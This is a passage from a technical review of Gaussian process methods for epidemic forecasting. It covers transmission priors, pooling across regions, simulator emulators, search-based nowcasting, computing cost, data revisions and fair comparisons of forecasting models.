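where *s* is the GP's standard deviation, *T* is the length of the period and τ is a distance in days. The term ξ grows with τ and with how quickly the true growth can change. For the paper's values of δ = 0.05, *T* = 50 and τ = 5, √γ is 3.1, so the bound is wider than an ordinary 95% interval even before adding ξ.

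The theorem requires an observation within τ days of every predicted day, so with τ = 5 it does not apply to days 6 to 20 of the forecasts. Setting τ to 20 would include those days but make ξ larger. The analyst also has to assume a limit on how fast growth can change, and a sudden outbreak may exceed that limit.

### Markov priors for R_t

Sebastian and Minin looked for priors that are smooth but easier to compute than a general GP. If a process is Markov, meaning that its current state contains everything from its past that helps to predict its future, the computer can multiply simple probabilities for each step instead of inverting a large matrix.

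A random walk is Markov, but its path is jagged. Sebastian and Minin favour integrated Brownian motion, in which the slope of log *R*<sub>t</sub> follows a random walk and log *R*<sub>t</sub> is the integral of that slope. The state is the current level and slope. They also tested a second-order random walk, which is the discrete-time version, and an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is like a random walk with a pull towards *R*<sub>t</sub> = 1.

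They tested each prior on 100 simulated year-long outbreaks by comparing the estimated *R*<sub>t</sub> with the true values. For one outbreak, they also re-estimated *R*<sub>t</sub> each week using only the data available by then. The last column of the table gives the share of weeks in which the 95% interval for the latest *R*<sub>t</sub> was entirely on the correct side of 1.

| Prior | Coverage, whole outbreak | Interval width, whole outbreak | Interval width, latest week | Correct direction, latest week |
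|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 99.4% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 77% |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 82% |
| Second-order random walk | 95.3% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 93.8% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Matérn 3/2 GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub> | 92.9% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 80% |
| EpiNow2 default | 97.1% | 0.22 | 0.72 | 73% |

EpiNow2 gave the most accurate estimates for the whole outbreak but the widest intervals for the latest week, which is where a forecast starts. The same happened with real data from San Francisco in December 2020. Most of the smooth priors indicated growth quickly, while EpiNow2's intervals included 1 for longer. In Los Angeles, which had far more cases, the choice of prior mattered less.

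The evidence for integrated Brownian motion in real time is weak. In the last column, it was correct in 37 of 44 weeks and EpiNow2 in 32, all from one simulated outbreak without reporting delays. The study also did not forecast counts. This prior has a drawback for that task because it extends the latest slope indefinitely. If log *R*<sub>t</sub> is rising by 0.1 a week, the central forecast for *R*<sub>t</sub> in ten weeks is 2.7 times its current value.

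### Sharing information between places

When several places have outbreaks of the same disease, data from one may help to estimate transmission in another. Bouranis, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics*, split each place's transmission curve into a shared part and a local part, each with its own GP:

$$x_i(t)=m(t)+D_i(t),\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_D^2}$$

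Here *m* is the shared curve, *D*<sub>i</sub> is place *i*'s departure from it, and the σ² terms are their variances. The model is exchangeable, meaning swapping the places' labels does not change the prior. The correlation ρ between two places at the same time controls how much they share, and the model estimates ρ from the data.

In simulations with ten series and a ρ of 0.67, sharing reduced the mean absolute error by about 3%. With a ρ of 0.09 it made almost no difference, and when the series were independent it barely increased the error.

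The team then predicted *R*<sub>t</sub> one week ahead in 11 European countries in early 2022. Sharing data between countries reduced the mean absolute error from 0.0072 to 0.0067. Both errors are tiny because the targets were another model's smooth estimates of *R*<sub>t</sub>, and the result may not carry over to noisy case counts. The estimate of ρ was 0.68 for Poland but only 0.01 for Finland, so some countries gained little from the others' data.

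Bouranis and colleagues also modelled chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, on two groups of islands. A GP that let transmission change over time fitted much better than a model with rainfall and a fixed level for each island, but sharing information between islands brought no clear improvement. For COVID-19 deaths in four English age groups, sharing information between groups helped greatly with a Brownian motion kernel but not at all with a squared exponential one. Both comparisons used estimates of how well the models predict single observations left out of the data, which is closer to filling gaps than to forecasting.

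### Earlier models of infection rates and death curves

Placing a GP on transmission goes back at least to *Bayesian non-parametric inference for stochastic epidemic models using Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Kypraios and O'Neill, 2016), which keeps the SIR model but lets its infection rate vary over time. New infections occur at the rate β(*t*)*X*(*t*)*Y*(*t*), where *X* is the number of susceptible people and *Y* the number of infectious people. A GP, transformed to stay between zero and an upper limit, describes β(*t*). The data contain only the times when cases were detected, so the paper uses MCMC to infer the infection times along with β(*t*).

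For a smallpox outbreak in Nigeria with 30 cases among 120 people, the estimated rate rose and then fell slightly, staying close to the constant rate from a standard SIR model. Constant rates were also reasonable for a respiratory outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha. The GP was therefore a useful check on the parametric model, though the study made no forecasts. The calculation took one to two hours for 100 infections and three to five hours for 200.

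Xu and colleagues also analysed ten years of measles in London, using a periodic kernel with a period fixed at one year. They found almost no difference in the infection rate from year to year, but the analysis could not have shown one because this kernel repeats exactly every year.

*When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) combines a transmission equation with a GP on the outcome itself. This model, the compartmental GP, forecasts COVID-19 deaths instead of cases because testing differed so much between countries. The mean function of each country's GP is the death curve from an SEIR model, which adds to SIR a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious. A second GP, shared across 170 countries, predicts the SEIR parameters from 35 country characteristics and 9 lockdown measures, so countries with similar characteristics and policies get similar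 curves.

The table gives the absolute errors in 14-day forecasts of total deaths in the United States.

| Model | Forecast of 11 April 2020 | Forecast of 25 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmental GP | 4,518 | 611 |
| Compartmental GP, US data only | 8,260 | 881 |
| CDC ensemble | 8,188 | 5,091 |
| Plain SEIR | 24,189 | 21,314 |

On each date, a competing model also did slightly better than the compartmental GP. Qian and colleagues' model had the lowest mean absolute error for daily deaths in six of nine countries, at both 14 and 30 days. The US-only version did worse than the full model, so part of the accuracy came from other countries' data. The forecast also depends on future lockdown measures, which are rarely certain in advance.

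### GPs that stand in for simulators

Some epidemiological GPs, called emulators, predict the results of a simulator instead of forecasting a case series. In *Gaussian process emulation for exploring complex infectious disease models*, Langmüller, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2025) built a simulator loosely inspired by dengue that follows every person through 10,000 locations. It has eight settings, including infectivity, mobility and the strength of the seasons. Exploring all their combinations would take far too many runs, so the team trained GPs to predict the simulator's results.

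The inputs to an emulator are the simulator's settings, not weeks. In this study, separate GPs predicted the probability of an outbreak, the highest share of people infectious at once and the length of the outbreak. Training began with 5,000 combinations of settings, each simulated 100 times. The team then added 1,000 combinations at a time, mostly where the GP's predictions were uncertain.

The team used the emulators to find that infectivity and mobility had the most influence on the simulated epidemics, and to estimate infectivity from more than 1,000 dengue epidemics in Colombia. An emulator's uncertainty describes only how well it predicts the simulator and does not measure whether the simulator matches a real epidemic. To forecast next month's cases, an analyst would still need a simulator that produces a case series and a way to fit it to current data.

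### What a transmission model needs

A wrong generation interval affects the estimate of *R*<sub>t</sub> more than it affects the forecast. In the weekly example, cases grow by 32% a week when *R*<sub>t</sub> is 1.5. If the analyst wrongly assumes that all onward infections happen exactly two weeks later, the same growth implies an *R*<sub>t</sub> of 1.74. Both models still predict 32% weekly growth if *R*<sub>t</sub> stays constant. The error matters more when officials use *R*<sub>t</sub> to judge how much they need to reduce transmission.

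Wrong assumptions about reporting affect the forecast. The New Zealand model assumes that a constant share of infections become reported cases. If that share doubled over two weeks while infections stayed level, the counts would imply an *R*<sub>t</sub> between 1.1 and 1.2, and the model would predict growth that was not happening. The model also assumes that a SARS-CoV-2 infection takes 6.3 days on average to appear in the reports, so the data contain little information about the latest week's *R*<sub>t</sub>, and the prior largely determines the estimate.

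A model can also track how many people are still susceptible, so that its forecasts turn down as immunity builds. The chikungunya model of Bouranis and colleagues does this by subtracting reported cases from the population. If many infections go unreported, the model overestimates how many people are susceptible and predicts the downturn too late. The New Zealand model doesn't track susceptibility, so its *R*<sub>t</sub> has to include the effect of immunity.

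Forecasts depend more on the assumed path of *R*<sub>t</sub> as the horizon grows. In the weekly example, the forecast after two weeks is 139 cases if *R*<sub>t</sub> is held constant and 131 if it is allowed to return to 1, but after twelve weeks the forecasts are 2,206 and 252. Modelling transmission is therefore most useful for forecasting a few weeks ahead in an epidemic that is already larger than any on record. For a seasonal peak several months away, the New Zealand model does not include the usual seasonal pattern, whereas a GP on counts can learn it from past years. A kernel that links *R*<sub>t</sub> to the same time in earlier years could add this pattern, but it would need several seasons of data.

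## Data, extra inputs and computing that the method needs

Ten years of weekly surveillance provide 520 case counts but only ten epidemic peaks. The 520 counts are plenty for a GP to estimate how closely neighbouring weeks resemble each other and how much individual reports scatter. A forecast of next season also depends on how much seasons differ, and each year adds only about one observation of that. Daily reporting would provide seven times as many counts over the same ten years, but the number of peaks would stay the same.

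### What each extra season adds

Suppose a GP describes the logarithm of the peak height, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between the peaks of any two seasons. If the analyst knows the past peaks exactly, the forecast for the next one is a weighted average of those peaks and the prior mean. The only assumption behind the last column of the table is that every order of the seasons was equally likely.

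| Past seasons | Total weight on past peaks | Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance that the next peak is the highest yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.95 | 50% |
| 2 | 46% | 0.93 | 33% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.89 | 17% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.87 | 9% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.86 | 5% |

With more seasons, the forecast relies less on the prior, but its standard deviation barely falls because the next season will still differ from the average. A long record helps more with estimating the variance and the correlation, which the example takes as given. If seasons are independent, the estimated standard deviation of the log peak height has a standard error of about 35% after five seasons and 24% after ten. Rare kinds of season need even longer records, since a late epidemic that happens in one year out of ten is missing from 35% of ten-year records.

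### What a short record leaves to the prior

A GP can produce a forecast from very little data, but when the record is short, much of the forecast comes from the prior. *Gaussian process modelling of infectious diseases using the Greta software package* models weekly tuberculosis counts from 65 local areas in the English Midlands. The training data contained 6,760 counts but covered only two years, 2022 and 2023. The length-scale for time had a prior median of 1.07 (95% range 0.49 to 3.08) and a posterior median of 1.10 (95% range 0.44 to 3.82). The counts therefore added almost no information about how quickly tuberculosis rates change.

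The team also concluded that the data support a seasonal pattern, but adding a periodic kernel slightly worsened the model's leave-one-out score, from 4,768.8 to 4,771.6 (lower is better). Two years of data contain only one repeat of a yearly cycle, so the study was unlikely to establish whether cases follow a seasonal pattern.

A GP can still suit a small data set because it has few hyperparameters and averages over all the curves that fit the data instead of choosing one. The analyst can also add information that the record lacks, such as a fixed period of 52 weeks. But the usual formulas treat the hyperparameters as known, so intervals from a short series are often too narrow. Averaging over plausible hyperparameters by MCMC, as the tuberculosis team did, corrects this. It cannot make up for kinds of season that are missing from the data, which is one possible reason why the dengue GP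 of Johnson and colleagues did worse in Iquitos than in San Juan.

### Pooling across places

When one place has few seasons on record, data from other places may help. The gain is smaller than the number of places suggests, because neighbouring regions often have bad seasons in the same years. If peaks in 50 regions have a correlation of 0.5 within each year, their average estimates the typical peak about as precisely as the average of two independent regions would. Ten years of data from all 50 regions then give about as much information as 20 independent seasons, although they contain 500 regional seasons. With a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much as 85.

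A common way to pool is to multiply a kernel for places by a kernel for time:

$$k\big((p,t),(p',t')\big)=k_{\text{place}}(p,p')\,k_{\text{time}}(t,t')$$

Such a kernel is called separable. If every place has a count for every week and the model includes no noise, the place part cancels out of the forecast formula, so the forecast for a town depends only on that town's own past counts.

Under a separable kernel, pooling data across places helps mainly where counts are noisy, where some are missing or where a place has no record. For example, a model might have one current count from each of two towns, with a correlation of 0.8 between the towns and 0.88 between this week and next. With no noise, the forecast for the first town gives its own count a weight of 0.88 and the other town's count a weight of zero. These weights become 0.71 and 0.12 with a noise variance of 0.1, and 0.36 and 0.21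 with a noise variance of 1.

### Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Turkey

*Spatiotemporal prediction of infectious diseases using structured Gaussian processes* (Ak, Ergönül and colleagues, 2018) used a separable kernel to predict cases of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which people catch mainly from ticks. The data were monthly counts for Turkey's 81 provinces from 2004 to 2015, with 9,636 cases in total. The kernel compared provinces by latitude and longitude, and compared months by year, month number and whether the month was hot, warm or cold.

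The team set three tasks: predicting case counts for 2014 and 2015 in provinces with earlier records, predicting counts in provinces left out of the training data, and doing both at once. The table gives the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the test counts, so a constant forecast equal to the test average would score 1.

| Task | Random forest | Boosted trees | GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future months | 0.875 | 0.746 | 0.532 |
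| New provinces | 0.927 | 0.900 | 0.697 |
| New provinces in future months | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.720 |

For future months, the GP's forecasts had only a slightly higher correlation with the outcomes than those of the boosted trees (0.857 against 0.846). The GP was better at predicting the size of the counts, which the tree methods mostly underestimated.

The GP's lead in new provinces depended partly on which provinces the team left out. Over 100 random splits, its error was not significantly lower than the boosted trees' error for new provinces, or the random forest's error for new provinces in future months. Ak and colleagues did not compare the GP with each province's average for the same month in earlier years, which would have been a demanding benchmark for such a seasonal disease. They scored only point predictions, so the test did not evaluate the intervals.

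The team also varied the length of the training record. The error for future months was 1.015 with the last two years of data, 0.830 with four, 0.582 with six, 0.637 with eight and 0.532 with ten.

Part of this improvement probably comes from how they set the kernel widths. They fixed each width at the mean distance between training points rather than fitting it, so a shorter record gave a narrower kernel. Over all pairs of training months, the mean distance is about 0.5 years for a two-year record and 3.3 years for a ten-year one. The year part of the kernel then gives consecutive years a correlation of about 0.02 with the two-year record and 0.91 with the ten-year one. With two years of data, last year's epidemic has almost no effect on the forecast, and the model predicts close to zero cases, which would produce an error just above 1. A fixed width based on knowledge of the disease might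 have given much better forecasts from the same two years.

### Influenza in 49 US states

Senanayake, O'Callaghan and Ramos (2016), in *Predicting Spatio–Temporal Propagation of Seasonal Influenza Using Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, pooled weekly influenza data from 48 states and the District of Columbia. One data set had 402 weeks of Google Flu Trends, Google's search-based estimates of influenza, or 19,698 points. The other had 1,826 weeks of reported influenza-like illness from 1972 to 2006, or 89,474 points.

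Their kernel is the sum of a part for time, a part for place and the product of the two. The time part combines a yearly cycle, a slow trend and a short-term kernel whose length-scale can differ between summer and winter. To account for each state's size and shape, the team covered the state with a grid of points and averaged the kernel over all pairs of points.

They tested forecasts on 150 weeks of the Google data from 2013 to 2015. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over states.

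| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 1 year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.2900 |
| GP fitted to a subset of the data | 0.0156 | 0.0157 | 0.8642 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0068 | 0.0105 | 0.3586 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.0169 | 0.0211 | 1.6557 |

The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from similar past weeks, beat the GP two weeks ahead. According to Senanayake and colleagues, that method's forecasts roughly followed the last observation, so the GP had little advantage over a very simple rule at short horizons. They did not test an autoregression or score the intervals.

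The forecasting target, Google Flu Trends, is itself the output of a model, so the test measured how well a GP predicts Google's estimates rather than actual illness. The GP also used normal noise on untransformed values and sometimes forecast too much influenza outside the season. The team suggested trying a Poisson distribution next.

### Separate models for dengue in Barranquilla

Vieira, Mischaikow and colleagues argue in *Revealing Dengue Dynamics Through a Novel Bin-Wise Gaussian Process Model* that using one GP for a whole data set can hide local differences. For 20 areas of Barranquilla, Colombia, from 2018 to 2023, they paired each month's dengue cases per person with the next month's. They then sorted the 1,420 pairs into 32 bins, one for each combination of four socio-economic groups, two temperature ranges and four rainfall ranges, and fitted a separate GP to each bin.

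Each GP predicts next month's cases from this month's, and the team classified the bins by the course an outbreak would take. In some bins it would die out quickly, in others it would grow or oscillate repeatedly, and many bins were too uncertain to classify clearly. The team associated persistent dengue with heat, heavy rain and poorer areas.

The average bin has only 44 pairs, and the GPs share no data. Data from a month at 31.8°C don't inform predictions for a month at 31.6°C, because the boundary between bins is 31.7°C. The areas also lie in and around one city, so the six years contain only about 72 distinct months of weather, or an average of nine for each combination of temperature and rainfall. A single GP with temperature, rainfall and socio-economic group as inputs could share information between similar conditions and still let their effects differ.

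The classification is also fragile. In one bin, the model predicted growth with large oscillations when the team used all pairs, but a plateau when they used only months followed by another month in the same bin. Vieira and colleagues call the predictions robust but report no errors on held-out months and no comparison with a single GP. The study therefore offers a way to explore dengue data, but no evidence that binning improves forecasts. Its summary of earlier research also still has the placeholder "X–Y" where error figures should be.

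### Weather as an input

Observed weather can help forecast dengue cases, but only as far ahead as the weather takes to affect them. If rainfall affects cases eight weeks later, a forecast four weeks ahead can use rain that fell four weeks ago. A forecast twelve weeks ahead would need a forecast of the rainfall four weeks from now. In Brazil, Albinati and colleagues used lags at least as long as their four-week forecast horizon, so they didn't need weather forecasts.

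Late data shorten the warning further. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of cases but takes one week to reach the surveillance system, so in practice it gives one week's notice.

Errors in a weather forecast also carry over to the case forecast. If each extra degree raises log cases by 0.1 and the temperature forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, those errors alone add a standard deviation of 0.2 to the log case forecast. A GP that treats the predicted temperature as exact leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals.

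Even observed weather may add little once a model accounts for seasonality. *Statistical models of dengue fever*, a US study from Sandia National Laboratories by Link, Richter and colleagues, used a seasonal GP to model the usual infection rate in two regions. The researchers estimated a separate outbreak level for infections beyond the seasonal pattern and extrapolated it with an autoregressive moving average model. The forecasts were useful six to eight weeks ahead, and adding weather data related to mosquito breeding did not significantly improve their accuracy.

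The seasonal part may already contain most of the effect of weather, as in the Brazilian model. A modest improvement would also be hard to detect with few outbreaks in the data.

### Searches and tweets for current influenza rates

Search data can help estimate current illness rates because people look up symptoms before official reports appear. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015) used a GP to estimate the current US rate of influenza-like illness from Google searches. The researchers first selected relevant searches with a linear method called the Elastic Net. They then sorted these searches into ten clusters and gave each cluster its own squared exponential kernel, so that a sudden jump in one search, for example after a news story, would have less influence.

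The tests covered five influenza seasons from 2008 to 2013, with the model trained on earlier data each time. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error. Peak weeks are roughly the top 15% of each season.

| Model | All weeks | Peak weeks | Peak weeks of 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends method | 20.4% | 24.8% | 7.8% |
| Elastic Net | 11.9% | 15.8% | 29.9% |
| GP | 10.8% | 11.0% | 24.7% |

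The GP was slightly more accurate than the Elastic Net on average and had a larger advantage at the peaks, which is some evidence that a flexible relationship between searches and illness helps there. But the GP failed at the peak of the 2009–10 pandemic, the only one in the data. Its training data included no pandemic, so it could not learn how people search during one.

An autoregressive model that added two-week-old official rates to the GP's search-based estimates cut the GP's error to 7.3% over the last four seasons. The same model had an error of 14.3% without search data and 7.7% with the Elastic Net's estimates instead of the GP's, so most of the gain came from the search data and only a little from the GP. The model treated the GP's estimates as exact, so its intervals did not include the GP's uncertainty.

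In the winter of 2012–13, a cluster of searches about basketball injuries ("nba injury report") had 62.3% of the influence on the estimates, and a cluster about influenza had 31.5%. Basketball searches indicate that it is winter, but not how severe the influenza season is. If the basketball season moved, the model could estimate a change in influenza that had not happened. Lampos and colleagues acknowledge that the GP makes it harder to isolate the contribution of a single search.

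Models other than GPs can also use recent official data to correct poor search-based estimates. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) trained a random forest on the previous three weeks of Google estimates and of the official rates available at the time. This reduced the mean squared error of Google's estimates by 44%.

Social media posts can serve the same purpose. *Estimating the Population Impact of a New Pediatric Influenza Vaccination Program* (Wagner, Lampos and colleagues, 2017) used a GP to estimate influenza-like illness in England from 217 phrases on Twitter. The estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with doctors' reports and a mean absolute error of 2.42 cases per 100,000 people. However, the test weeks were chosen at random, which, as noted earlier, makes the task easier.

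None of these studies forecast future influenza. To do so from searches, a model would also have to predict what people will search for next month.

### Computing cost

Exact GP regression has to invert or factorise a matrix with one row and one column for each observation. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of observations, and the memory grows with the square. For one region with 520 weeks of data, this is not a serious burden. Fifty such regions have 26,000 observations, and the calculation takes 125,000 times as long. If one region takes a hundredth of a second, fifty take about 21 minutes, and the computer must repeat the calculation for every set of hyperparameters it tries.

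The table compares three methods for the 50 regions. Memory figures are for the largest matrix, at 8 bytes per number, and operation counts are approximate.

| Method | Largest matrix | Memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, any kernel | 26,000 × 26,000 | 5.4 GB | 18 trillion |
| Exact, separable kernel on a full grid | 520 × 520 | 2.2 MB | 140 million |
| 2,600 inducing points | 26,000 × 2,600 | 541 MB | 180 billion |

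A separable kernel saves so much because the large matrix is a Kronecker product, meaning that it consists of copies of the time matrix, each multiplied by one entry of the place matrix. The computer can break down the two small matrices separately:

$$K_{\text{place}}=U_pD_pU_p^{\top},\qquad K_{\text{time}}=U_tD_tU_t^{\top}$$

$$(K_{\text{place}}\otimes K_{\text{time}}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}=(U_p\otimes U_t)(D_p\otimes D_t+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(U_p\otimes U_t)^{\top}$$

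The *D* matrices are diagonal, so inverting the middle part takes one division per observation. With this method, Ak and colleagues made predictions from 9,720 counts in milliseconds, while the tree methods took minutes.

The shortcut gives the exact answer only if every place has a count for every week and the noise variance is the same throughout. The formula does not hold with missing reports, negative binomial counts or noise that varies between weeks. It also does not hold for most sums of kernels, including the one that Senanayake and colleagues used.

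Inducing points work with any kernel. They are a smaller set of *M* inputs that summarise the curve, and the model approximates the full matrix of *N* observations by

$$K_{NN}\approx K_{NM}K_{MM}^{-1}K_{MN}$$

The computation then grows with *NM*² instead of *N*³. Senanayake and colleagues reduced it further with stochastic variational inference, which updates the approximation from a small batch of observations at a time, so the computation per step is about *M*³ however long the record is. For their forecasts, they used one inducing point for every ten observations.

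Too few inducing points can erase a peak. With a squared exponential kernel, a length-scale of 2 weeks and inducing points 5 weeks apart, the approximation retains only 40% of the curve's variance halfway between two points. With points 2 weeks apart, it retains at least 97%. Short, steep epidemics therefore need the most inducing points, and using fewer to save computing time can remove the flexibility that made a GP attractive.

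*Gaussian process modelling of infectious diseases using the Greta software package* used 1,430 inducing points, covering all 65 areas but only every fifth week and the last one. If the team measured time in weeks, as the numbering suggests, the estimated length-scale was far shorter than the gaps between these weeks. The approximation could then hardly represent week-to-week changes, which may be why the data provided so little information about them. This type of approximation can also make uncertainty intervals too narrow far from the inducing points, for example in a forecast 26 weeks ahead.

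Even with this approximation, MCMC took days. The table gives the times on an ordinary processor (CPU) and on a graphics processor (GPU), which carries out many matrix operations at once.

| Model | CPU | GPU | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 191 hours | 75 hours | 61% |
| Most complex | 195 hours | 64 hours | 67% |

On the CPU, the model takes more than a week to run, so new weekly data would arrive before it finished. The GPU makes weekly forecasts possible, with a delay of about three days. The extra complexity made little difference to accuracy, since the average errors of all six models were within about 4% of one another.

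### Training on revised counts

All of these calculations treat the final recorded counts as the counts a forecaster would have had. A GP trained on final counts learns a noise variance that is too small for the newest reports, so it gives those reports too much weight. Testing on final counts also gives the model information that nobody had when the forecast would have been made.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the second problem. They re-examined COVID-19 hospitalisation forecasts from an AI system that writes forecasting programs. Its developers had reported a WIS 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's for the 2024/25 season, but they had used revised data, while the ensemble's forecasts were made in real time. The table groups the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. A relative WIS below 1 means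 the AI system scored better.

| Later revision of the latest count | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the data hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for 20% of the reported advantage. A revised version of the system later forecast the 2025/26 season in real time and came first for all three diseases in the comparison, so the method worked even though the original test was flawed. The same leak could favour a GP over forecasts that other teams made in real time.

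*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* reports that insurance claims, one possible extra input, can change substantially for weeks after their first release. A correlation between final claims and final cases therefore doesn't show that the claims data available at the time would have improved forecasts.

The share of cases missing from early reports varies greatly between diseases. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, reconstructed weekly dengue reports for Puerto Rico from individual records and found that only about 5% of the eventual cases had been reported within a week of diagnosis. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first report usually contained 70–90% of the eventual cases. Correcting for the delay almost always improved both accuracy and coverage.

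Scaling up the newest counts, as described earlier, gives a best guess but ignores its uncertainty. Beesley and colleagues therefore also drew many possible final counts, ran the forecasting model on each and combined the results. With a GP on log counts, a simpler option is to give the newest weeks a larger noise variance.

In the earlier two-week example, the average was 20 cases and week 1 had about 33. Suppose week 2 has only 3 reported cases so far, and usually 5% of the total is reported this early. With the raw count, the GP forecasts about 3 cases for week 3. Scaling the count up to 60 raises the forecast to 53, but one more report would have made the scaled count 80. If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, this uncertainty adds a noise variance of about 0.33 on the log scale. Including that variance lowers the forecast to 39 cases and raises the standard deviation of the log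 curve from 0.52 to 0.67.

Some uncertainty remains at a peak even when the data are complete. Plank and colleagues found that New Zealand's influenza and RSV admissions changed little after release. Yet the gap between their real-time and end-of-season estimates was largest near the peaks, when the model's results suggested that admissions were continuing to rise.

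## How the method compares with other forecasting models

Besides not testing on revised counts, a fair forecasting comparison should have all the models forecast the same quantity for the same places and dates, over several seasons. It should also include a simple baseline and score whole distributions as well as single numbers. The published comparisons that include a GP meet only some of these conditions.

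### What makes a comparison fair

Teams in a forecasting challenge often skip some weeks or places. A plain average of their scores then favours teams that skipped the difficult ones. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, corrected for this when they evaluated the 2023/24 season of FluSight, CDC's influenza challenge. They compared each pair of models only on the forecasts that both had made. If *W*<sub>m</sub> and *W*<sub>j</sub> are the mean WIS of models *m* and *j* on those shared forecasts, and *M* is the number of models, then

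$$\theta_m=\left(\prod_{j\neq m}\frac{W_m}{W_j}\right)^{1/(M-1)},\qquad \text{relative WIS}=\frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

One team submitted 69% of the forecasts. Its mean WIS was 42.6, better than the baseline's 48.5, but its relative WIS, which corrects for the missing forecasts, was 1.28, or 28% worse than the baseline.

Results from a single season can also mislead. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models beat the FluSight baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). In 2023–24, 16 of the teams' 27 models beat it, according to Ray and colleagues.

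Claims about peaks can also mislead, because the analyst usually picks the peak weeks after seeing the counts. Suppose a season is equally likely to peak at 20 or 100 cases. A forecaster who always predicts 100 would get the best possible score on a test restricted to severe seasons, but would be wrong by 80 cases in mild ones. A score for peak weeks therefore means little without the score for all weeks.

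Developers also know their own model best and may tune it carefully while running the other models on standard settings. A GP can therefore look worse in a paper about another method than in a paper about GPs.

### GPs as baselines in the 2014/15 influenza season

Saad and Mansinghka (2018), in *Temporally-Reweighted Chinese Restaurant Process Mixtures*, used GPs as baselines for a new method, which is also non-parametric. Their method sorts weeks into regimes, such as the rise before a peak, the peak itself and the decline, and the number of regimes can grow with the data. The probability that a week belongs to regime *k* is proportional to

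$$n_k\,G_k(\text{recent weeks})$$

where *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of earlier weeks in the regime and *G*<sub>k</sub> measures how well the latest ten weeks match the run-up to those earlier weeks. Suppose a quiet regime has 30 weeks and a rising regime has 10, but the latest weeks match the rising regime six times as well. Leaving aside the chance of a new regime, the rising one then gets a probability of two thirds.

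Saad and Mansinghka used weekly rates of influenza-like illness in ten US regions, starting in 1998, along with minimum temperatures and counts of tweets about influenza. They held out the 2014/15 season and forecast up to ten weeks ahead, moving forward one week at a time. At each step the latest influenza figure was two weeks old, as it would have been in practice.

Two of the baselines were GPs on the influenza series alone. One added a squared exponential kernel to a periodic kernel, the other multiplied them, and the two performed similarly. A third GP modelled influenza, weather and tweets together, but the software offered no periodic kernel, so this GP had difficulty fitting the seasonal pattern. It did no better than methods that used influenza data alone.

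The new method had the lowest average error at every horizon when it used all three series. With influenza data alone, it performed about as well as the two periodic GPs. Its lead therefore seems to come from using the weather and tweet data successfully rather than from modeling the influenza curve better.

The GPs' intervals were wider than the new method's, even after the peak, when the data contained little noise. Using a single noise variance for the whole year would have this effect. The study measured average errors but not coverage, and its ten regional series all come from the same winter.

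### The GP as the main model

In *Influenza Forecasting Framework based on Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer and Yaesoubi (2020) proposed a GP as the main forecasting model and expected the framework to play a key role in future influenza forecasting. Using CDC data on influenza-like illness, they reported accurate forecasts with "small but reliable uncertainty estimation" and performance competitive with several state-of-the-art benchmarks. This is a weaker claim than outperforming those benchmarks. A direct comparison with newer models soon followed.

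### EpiFNP, a neural relative of the GP

Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt*, ran that test. One of their nine baselines was a recent GP model for influenza, probably Zimmer and Yaesoubi's. Their own model, EpiFNP, keeps the idea of a kernel but applies it to features that a neural network learns. The network reads the season so far and turns it into a list of numbers *u*. It does the same for each past season, and the kernel then compares the lists:

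$$\kappa(u,u')=\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert u-u'\rVert^2\right)$$

This is the squared exponential kernel in different notation. EpiFNP uses its value as the probability of linking the current season to a past one. With γ = 1, a past season at a distance of 0.5 has a 78% chance of a link, and one at a distance of 2 has a 2% chance. The model draws the links at random many times. Each time, it calculates a normally distributed forecast from the linked seasons, a summary of all past seasons and the current season's features.

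Johnson and colleagues' dengue GP also matched seasons, but they chose its features, starting level and severity, by hand. EpiFNP's features can also describe the shape of the curve. EpiFNP's forecast intervals can widen in response to the counts, unlike those of an ordinary GP with fixed hyperparameters. Around the peaks of one season, EpiFNP's links to past seasons became less likely and its forecasts became more uncertain.

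The data cover 17 seasons of influenza-like illness in the United States, measured as a percentage of visits to doctors. The table gives average results for forecasts made four weeks ahead in the six seasons from 2014/15 to 2019/20. Kamarthi and colleagues reverse the sign of the log score, so lower is better in every column. The calibration score is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all interval levels.

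| Model | RMSE | Log score (reversed) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiFNP | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
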